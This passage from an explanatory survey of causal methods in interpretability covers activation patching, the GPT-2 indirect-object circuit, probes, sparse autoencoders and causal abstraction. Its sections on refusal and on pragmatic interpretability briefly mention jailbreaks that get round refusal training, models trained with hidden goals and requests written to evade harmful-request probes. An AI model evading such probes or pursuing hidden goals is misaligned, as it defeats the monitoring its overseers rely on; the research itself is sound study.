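- Direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

To measure the direct effect, we would give a patient the drug but hold aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug. To measure the indirect effect, we would withhold the drug but give the patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug. Pearl notes that doctors usually can't do either, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. We can make both measurements on a network in a few runs.

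The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works for this patient only with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, both effects are zero, but the total effect is recovery.

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron (a single activation in a layer), the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it takes when the word is "man".

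They also studied *attention heads*, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. The smallest standard GPT-2 model has 144 of them. For a set of sentences about occupations, changing only 10 heads had as large an effect as changing all 144.

Some researchers use the same terms but treat the component itself as the cause. McGrath and colleagues define a layer's total effect as the change in the output when they overwrite that layer. Its direct effect is the change that remains when all other activations are held at their original values.

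### Activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect in a network means copying an activation from one run into another, which is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a question about where a model recalls facts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
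2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for other activations.

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Comparing these two prompts locates the parts that handle the landmark. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead locate the parts that handle the language. The test can't detect parts that do the same thing for both prompts, such as recording that the answer is a place.

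Patching uses a "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a "corrupted" prompt, which doesn't, and it can go in two directions. *Restoring* (or "denoising") copies a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back. *Removing* (or "noising") copies a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value was needed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also tests sufficiency by restoring, but it tests necessity by ablation, which can use zeros or averages instead of values from a second prompt.

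Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that removing a component and restoring it can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the output, but removing only one has no effect. A researcher who tried only removal or only restoration could therefore miss both components.

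Restoring a late component can also make it look solely responsible for the answer. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by copying "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", after which a neuron responds to the pair. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean value already contains the result of the copying step.

### Why the shares do not add up

Consider a network with an input x, two internal activations and an output:

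h₁ = 2x, h₂ = x, y = h₁ + 3h₂ + h₁h₂

Moving x from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 7. The table shows what happens when we patch one activation at a time.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | y | Change from the unpatched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| x = 0, h₁ restored | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| x = 0, h₂ restored | 0 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | |
| x = 1, h₁ removed | 0 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| x = 1, h₂ removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | −5 |

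Restoring gives shares of 2 and 3, which total 5, while removing gives 4 and 5, which total 9. The totals differ because the product h₁h₂ adds 2 to the output only when both activations have their x = 1 values. Restoring just one activation leaves the product at zero, so the restoring shares omit this 2. Removing either activation makes the product zero, so the removing shares count it twice.

The shares do add up if we restore the activations one after the other. Restoring h₁ first adds 2, and then restoring h₂ adds 5. In the opposite order, h₂ adds 3 and h₁ adds 4. Both orders reach 7, but each credits the product term to whichever activation is restored second. Averaging over the two orders gives h₁ a share of 3 and h₂ a share of 4, but this is a convention for dividing the credit. There is no single answer to how much of the 7 is due to h₁ unless we specify the state of h₂.

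*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. For any component, the total effect is the sum of what restoring the component adds, what restoring everything that bypasses it adds, and an interaction. Here that is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. Restoring the component measures only the first term, 2, while removing it measures the first term plus the interaction, 2 + 2 = 4. The two methods therefore estimate different quantities, and using more prompts will not remove the difference.

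The interaction depends on how much the component changes, how much the rest changes, and how strongly the later computation combines them. In the example, it is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, or 29% of the total. If x moved only from 0 to 0.1, the interaction would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, less than 4% of a total of 0.52. In a linear model, the interaction is always zero.

This explains why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 nearly added up to the total effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that changing "she" to "he" barely changes the prompt, which limits the interaction. Across all the heads in the smallest model, the correlation between the rankings from restoring and removing was 0.996 on a task where one word switched between singular and plural, but only about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts.

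### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known use of these methods is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a search for the circuit behind one simple ability of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of them.

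They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The corrupted prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. To test one connection at a time, they used *path patching*, which changes what one component sends to a chosen later component while the other heads keep their original values. They then examined which words each head drew information from and what it output.

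They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps match a simple procedure:

- *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on the position of the first occurrence. Two other classes provide a second route to the same information.
- *S-inhibition heads* use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
- *Name mover heads* copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

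The other two classes are heads that make the right answer less likely and backup heads that copy the name when someone removes the name movers. There is especially direct evidence that the name movers copy names. The researchers calculated what these heads would write if the heads drew only on a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

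To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and measuring the gap in performance. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a targeted search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, so the circuit omits something that matters when parts of it are missing.

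The account also predicted that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) uses this circuit as an example of the unstated assumption that the patched components account for all the causal pathways. This is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it failed. They also left out the blocks between the attention layers, although the model could not do the task when all of these blocks after the first were removed.

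The circuit has since become a common benchmark, and newer measurements show how much its parts interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring one name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. Removing all 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name when it is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing the name movers and their backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 that their separate effects would predict.

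### Numbers instead of concepts

The causal graph of a network is correct by construction, but its variables are numbers such as "activation 212 in layer 5". An explanation of the model's behaviour needs variables such as "this name has occurred before". Millière and Buckner note in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a language model in full as one enormous mathematical function without explaining why it behaves as it does in a given context. Researchers therefore have to group the numbers into larger units.

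*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the options for mediators. A direction is a weighted sum of activations, such as 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, and a subspace is a set of several directions.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | There are few to test | It carries so much information that an effect explains little |
| Attention head | It moves information between words, and heads are easy to list | Its output contains many numbers and usually has several roles |
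| Neuron | It is the smallest built-in unit | Many respond to several unrelated things |
| Group of neurons | It can capture a concept that is spread over several neurons | The number of possible groups is astronomical |
| Direction or subspace | It can capture a concept as a weighted mixture of neurons | There are infinitely many, so researchers have to learn them from data |
| Non-linear unit | It can capture patterns such as the circle of weekdays | There are few methods for finding one |

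Neurons and attention heads are part of the network's own program, so a researcher can test them one by one. To test a direction in activation space, the researcher needs additional weights that are not in that program. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns these weights for a causal model that the researcher proposes in advance. The search can introduce errors that do not come from the network.

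Using built-in units does not avoid the problem. Suppose a neuron responds to animal names, capital letters and digits. Setting it to zero is a clean intervention on the neuron, but a poor one on the property "the text mentions an animal". It also affects the output through the other two properties, which violates Woodward's condition that an intervention affect the output only through the intended cause.

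*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) suggests using a network's behaviour to decide how to divide it into parts, as philosophers recommend for mechanisms in biology. Wang and colleagues did this when they grouped attention heads by their role in choosing a name. But those groups describe what the heads do in one task, and the same heads may do something else in other text.

### Are the mechanisms separable?

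Concepts would be easier to study if each had its own unit that could be changed without disturbing the others. Whether a network looks separable can depend on the choice of units, even in the two-activation example. Let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. The same output is then

y = 2s − d + (s² − d²)/4

This formula contains no product of s and d, so the two no longer interact. Restoring s raises the output by 8.25, restoring d lowers it by 1.25, and removing either one reverses its effect. The shares add up to 7 in both directions. Both descriptions are true of the same arithmetic, but neither gives the meaning of any of the four variables.

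In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such changes of units in trained networks. They used a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damaging one part impairs one function but spares another, and damaging a second part does the reverse. Their small networks had learned 11 tasks from cognitive science, such as responding in the direction opposite to a signal or reporting which of two signals was stronger.

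In one type of network, most neurons were active in both tasks. Ablating the neurons most specialised for each task produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). Rotating the activations mixes neurons much as s and d mix h₁ and h₂, and ablating the resulting subspaces gave a score of 0.37. More flexible linear mixtures gave 0.47. In a second type of network, ablating groups of neurons gave 0.59 without any mixing.

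This is good evidence that functions can be separable even when neurons are not, but the two tasks were an easy case because they shared no computational requirements. For larger language and vision models, Saha and colleagues relied mainly on a weaker test that did not involve an intervention. They checked whether sentences with the same meaning or the same grammar lay close together in the corresponding subspace.

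The interactions in the GPT-2 circuit are the strongest evidence against separability. They are compatible with Saha and colleagues' result, which separated one task from another, because the interacting heads all contribute to the same task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 small networks that researchers had built by compiling known programs into weights, with a separate subspace for each program variable. They found essentially no interaction in 99 of these networks. A method that works on these networks may therefore fail on a trained one, where nobody assigned the variables to separate subspaces.

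## What do probes, feature descriptions and interventions each show about a model?

Much of the evidence about a network's internal workings comes from observing it as it runs. Researchers record activations, find that they predict some property of the text or image, and write that the network "encodes" or "represents" that property. This evidence is a correlation, like the one between storks and births. Researchers must intervene on the activations to find out whether they affect the output.

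### How a probe can read what a network ignores

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. The network's weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. For example, the later layers might give zero weight to the activations that the probe uses.

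The property may also correlate with something else that the network computes. Suppose a network receives only the birds, cut out of the photos in the first section, and learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds perfectly. Although the network never received the backgrounds, a probe on its activations could predict them correctly 86% of the time, because that is how often the background matches the bird.

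A probe can learn a task itself instead of extracting the answer from the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly by memorising facts about individual words, such as that "table" is usually a noun. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label. If the probe does equally well on the random labels, its score on the original task reveals little about what the network has learned.

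### Removing a property and editing one

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT relies on the grammatical properties that probes can detect in it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

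| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |

The probe could detect where phrases started, but deleting this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Deleting part-of-speech information did make it worse. The control matters most in the last row, where the procedure deleted 585 directions. Deleting that many random directions already lowered accuracy by 38 points, so only the further drop of 44 points is evidence that BERT uses the detailed parts of speech.

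The result for phrases is narrow because it comes from a test in which the input included the word BERT was predicting, which also explains BERT's high accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.25. They also suggest that earlier layers may have used the information before the point they tested.

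In other cases, editing the activations a probe reads changes the model's output as expected. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves, with no rules or pictures of the board, and learned to name a legal next move 99.99% of the time. A non-linear probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights.

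To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed, then continued the computation. Before the edit, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 2.68 squares on average. After the edit, they differed by 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Generic damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce the right moves, and the network could not have memorised them for impossible boards. This is strong evidence that the edited activations influence the network's predictions as a representation of the board should.

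Linear probes had done poorly on the same network, with error rates above 20%. But *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that later researchers found a closely related linear representation of the board, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent.

### Newer tests of what networks use

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose a closing bracket, a network must identify the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also recover how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Deleting the few directions that carried these two properties had almost no effect. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket's position to its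 partner, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the numbers that decide where attention goes, they found that the same depth and distance directions help to steer it. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the output did not depend on the information at that point, under that kind of deletion. The network may still use the information elsewhere. These networks had just two layers, with one attention head in each, so larger ones may behave differently.

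Activations can also affect a model's output even when a probe can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch and its reverse in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the objects' activations, but they no longer affected the answer. The size of the mismatch also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a probe could recover a concept's broader category from all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions involved had only weak control over the predicted words.

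### Refusal at three levels

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some users write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round this training. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which conclusions the evidence supports at each of Pearl's three levels.

| Level | Experiment | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
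| Intervention | Overwrite the activations and compare refusal rates | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, find a change that would have led to refusal | This change would have produced refusal on this prompt | The same change will work on other prompts |

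The difference between the second and third rows is easy to miss. Suppose that overwriting a layer raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60%. This could happen because 40% of the prompts switched from compliance to refusal and none switched back, or because 60% switched to refusal and the original 20% switched to compliance. The average change is the same in both cases, so finding out what the overwrite does to a particular prompt requires running that prompt with and without it and comparing the results.

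Even thousands of such comparisons would not show that the layer is *the* mechanism. That would mean that refusal needs the layer and that no other pathway could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing at least the first part by removing components as well as restoring them. They make a similar point about steering, in which researchers add a fixed direction to the activations. If this reliably produces refusals, the direction can be used to control refusal, but it may combine several concepts and may not match any variable the model normally uses.

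### Sparse autoencoders and descriptions of features

A probe looks for a property that somebody chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from the activations alone. Its motivation is the *superposition hypothesis*, according to which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

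x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, and each z, which is zero or positive, measures how active that feature is. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that encourages using few features. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first plus four of the second reconstruct x exactly, and so do five units of the third. The penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the description with one active feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, where an activation vector has 2,304 numbers.

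There are too many features to examine by hand, so researchers show a language model passages in which a feature is active and ask it for a description, such as "legal terminology". They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other passages. A high score means the description correlates with the feature's activity. Researchers don't change the feature or measure its effect on the output in this procedure, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses the feature.

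Descriptions can also score well when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes. When a word received a new random input vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

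Features of a random network can probably be described accurately because the network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. A feature can therefore track that word, and a description that names the word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features mostly responded to one word or a few, while those of trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The average score does not detect this difference.

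Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network, keeping some of its parts at or near their random starting values. Descriptions of its features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. On a test of how precisely editing features changes a chosen output, the partly random autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. The second comparison is more worrying because editing is an intervention. A successful edit shows that the chosen features can control the output, but features barely shaped by training can apparently do so too.

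Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but they recovered mostly the common features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, and the best recovered 43%.

Sparse autoencoders can still help show what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements incorrectly and studied a probe for truth in the model. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for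 features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

Some of this gap arose because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% versus 8.5%, when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Being able to change the model's answers also did not mean being able to control its honesty. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", and the model became no more accurate.

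### The assumptions behind the methods

Lin and Liu (2026) criticised the GPT-2 circuit discussed in the last section. Their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, also examined whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. One person coded the main text of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder judged that eight of the ten at least partly substituted a performance measure, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves, for an argument that the mechanism caused the behaviour.

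Two people then coded 30 papers from titles, abstracts and publication details. They recorded no section on assumptions in any of them, but this adds very little evidence because an abstract would rarely mention one. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a performance measure for an argument, depending on how disagreements were settled. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.26 for disclosure of assumptions to 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract. The researchers also picked the original ten papers deliberately, so the results can't show how common the problem is. A missing section also doesn't mean that nobody checked the assumptions, as the completeness tests on the GPT-2 circuit illustrate.

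The list of assumptions for each method is the more useful part of the work. Alignment search looks for parts of a network that behave like the variables of a simple causal model.

| Method | What has to be true for the causal conclusion |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include all the causal pathways. Patching does not switch on a dormant pathway. The output measure captures the behaviour of interest. |
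| Feature dictionaries (sparse autoencoders) | The directions are the network's own, not one of many equally good sets. Each feature stands for a single concept and cannot be split further. No important feature is missing. |
| Alignment search | The match between the network and the causal model survives interventions. The search has found a real match, not an artefact of fitting. |
| Probing with ablation | The property sits in a few neurons or a small subspace. The ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour comes from losing that property and nothing else. |

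Several of these have already failed in practice. Lin and Liu cite a comparison of sparse autoencoders of different sizes in which the smaller one lacked about a third of the larger one's features, which is hard to reconcile with a single correct set of features. In the bracket networks, deleting a property at one point wrongly suggested that the networks did not use it at all, which is the danger described in the last row.

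Joshi and colleagues studied how papers word their claims. Claude Opus 4.5 compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and 53.5% of the claims could imply more than the method supported. Typically, a paper used "encodes" for a probing result or "the circuit" for a patching result. The share falls to 47% if one excuses phrases that may only be convention. Language models did most of the labeling, and people checked 43 of the claims. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the claims and does not show that the findings are wrong.

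Both groups want researchers to state more in advance. Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the GPT-2 circuit, one assumption would be that patching does not activate parallel pathways.

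Joshi and colleagues ask for three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the study is trying to measure, such as the change in refusal rate on a stated set of prompts. The *intervention class* is the set of changes the claim covers, and the *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The equivalence class seems the most valuable addition, because naming a rival explanation gives readers something to test, whereas a researcher can list assumptions as a formality. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes using a language model to automate part of the checking by looking for evidence on each point of a checklist for circuits.

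### What a statistical certificate covers

Stating the estimand also lets researchers report how precisely an experiment has measured it. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when they look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that account for this early stopping.

The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each test. Let θ be the average score over that whole population of tests, and Cₙ the interval after n tests. For 95% confidence, the guarantee is

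P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

The researcher can therefore check after every test and stop at any time. In the simplest version, this flexibility widens the interval. After 2,000 tests, its margin is 0.070, compared with √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 2,000)) = 0.030 for a conventional interval that fixes the number of tests in advance. A more elaborate version, which uses the low variation in the scores, had a margin of about 0.005 on GPT-2 small. Researchers may also run more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, if they reweight the results to match the declared population. Picking the best of many circuits requires a further correction.

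Asiaee restored 13 attention heads in a model that had to complete a sentence with the right name, and recovered an average of 97.2% of the original behaviour. Asiaee needed 357 tests to certify that the true average was at least 95%. Restoring only three heads recovered 96.4% and also met the 95% threshold, after 840 tests, so we can't tell from the certificate which set of heads is the mechanism.

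The result also depends heavily on which interventions the researcher declares. In a test on handwritten digits, Asiaee compared a network with a simplified copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial replaced some of these units' values in both networks with their values from another image. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method solves estimation but leaves identification open, meaning that it can establish how well an explanation scores but not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

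### Is usefulness enough?

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They would judge research by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. One is to discover a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. Another is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They recommend starting with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only when these fail. By this standard, a probe that catches harmful requests is a success whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

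Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite cases where probes built on sparse-autoencoder features stopped working when the data changed. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, also warns that a proxy may drift further from the goal as researchers optimise for it.

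The pragmatic view is convincing for monitoring. The claim that a probe catches 95% of harmful requests is about association, and the right way to test it is on new requests, including ones written to evade the probe. A causal account would not guarantee better performance on those requests, since the strictly causal features in the sixteen-table study predicted worst in new domains. But the probe's accuracy is the wrong evidence if an engineer plans to delete the direction the probe found and expects the behaviour to disappear. Probes could detect phrase boundaries in BERT, for example, but deleting that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words.

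## How is a network shown to carry out a particular algorithm?

A network that adds three digits a, b and c could compute a + b first and then add c, or compute b + c first and then add a. Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so ordinary outputs can't show which one the network uses. A probe might read both partial sums from the activations, and an ablation might show that a certain layer matters, but neither would identify the algorithm. The two algorithms give different results when a researcher changes a partial sum partway through the computation.

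Researchers treat the algorithm as a simple causal model of the network and specify how the network's activations translate into the algorithm's variables. They can then intervene on the network and translate the resulting state, or translate first and make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. If the two results always agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

### Swapping a partial sum

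*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with the three-digit task. Its basic experiment, the *interchange intervention*, pairs activation patching in the network with the same swap in the algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that location L in the network stores a + b. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 1).

1. Run the network on the source and save the activations at L.
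2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite L with the saved activations. Record the output.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The partial sum takes its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, and c keeps its value from the base, 3. The algorithm's output is 12.
4. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

Other hypotheses about L predict other outputs:

| What L supplies to the later layers | Output after the swap |
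|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| c only | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| The finished total | 10 |
| Nothing they use | 6 |

An output of 12 also shows that the later layers took c from the base input and not from L, even if a probe could read c from L.

A single swap may not distinguish the two algorithms, because they sometimes predict the same output. If the base's digits are a, b and c and the source's are a′, b′ and c′, a network that stores a + b should output a′ + b′ + c after the swap, and one that stores b + c should output a + b′ + c′. These are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c. This holds for the source that Geiger and colleagues used, (4, 5, 6), because each digit is 3 larger than in the base, so both algorithms predict 12. This was not a problem for their illustration, which tests only one hypothesis and covers all pairs of inputs.

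*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = average over bases b and sources s of [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the network stores a + b at L, the accuracy is 100%. If it stores b + c there and the digits are random, the hypothesis that it stores a + b scores 6.7%, which is how often a and c change by the same amount between the two inputs. A complete test would also swap the location that is supposed to hold c, both alone and together with L.

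When the source is the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and the score measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. Task accuracy and interchange-intervention accuracy can differ widely. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version of BERT that was excellent at its task but had very low interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm being tested.

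### How the definition developed

The theory behind the test is older than its use on networks. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) examines when a detailed causal model and a simpler one describe the same system. It gives total cholesterol as an example of a simpler model that fails. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but it is the sum of two types, one harmful and one protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so setting the total to a given value has no single effect.

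Their definition of an *exact transformation* rules such cases out. It uses a function τ, which translates states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and a function ω, which translates interventions. For a network N, an algorithm A and every intervention i under consideration, the requirement is

τ(state of N after i) = state of A after ω(i)

The original version compares probability distributions, but for a network without random steps it reduces to this equation. Every intervention on the simple model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model. If one intervention on the detailed model extends another by setting additional variables, the translation must preserve that order.

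*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that this definition is too permissive, because researchers can choose ω separately from τ. For example, two models might both have the variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₁ causes X₂ and the two are always equal. In the second, neither variable affects the other. If we only ever set X₁ in the first model, and only ever set both variables to the same value in the second, the results match perfectly. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

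Beckers and Halpern therefore made ω follow from τ, so that the way states are translated also determines how interventions are translated. They also defined a stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the simple model summarises a separate group of detailed variables. Any detailed variables left over go into a group that the simple model leaves out. In their example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the simple model contains only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting its total, but setting one person's vote does not correspond to any intervention on the simple model, so the abstraction does not cover it.

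The 2021 work on networks adopted constructive abstraction, with sets of neurons as the groups. This requires each variable to have its own neurons, which is often unrealistic because one neuron can contribute to several concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by allowing interventions that change one part of what a group of neurons computes without changing the rest, provided that they behave like ordinary interventions. Setting two different variables must have the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice must leave only the second value.

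They also show that every constructive abstraction consists of three simplifications. In the digit network, we would ignore the neurons that play no part in the algorithm, merge the neurons at L into one variable, and treat all the activation patterns that stand for 9 as the same value. Many methods in earlier sections, including mediation analysis, circuit analysis and ablation, are tests of very simple abstractions. An ablation, for example, tests a model consisting of an input, an output and an on-off switch.

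### Distributed alignment search

A small network shows why groups of neurons aren't enough. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built one that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1:

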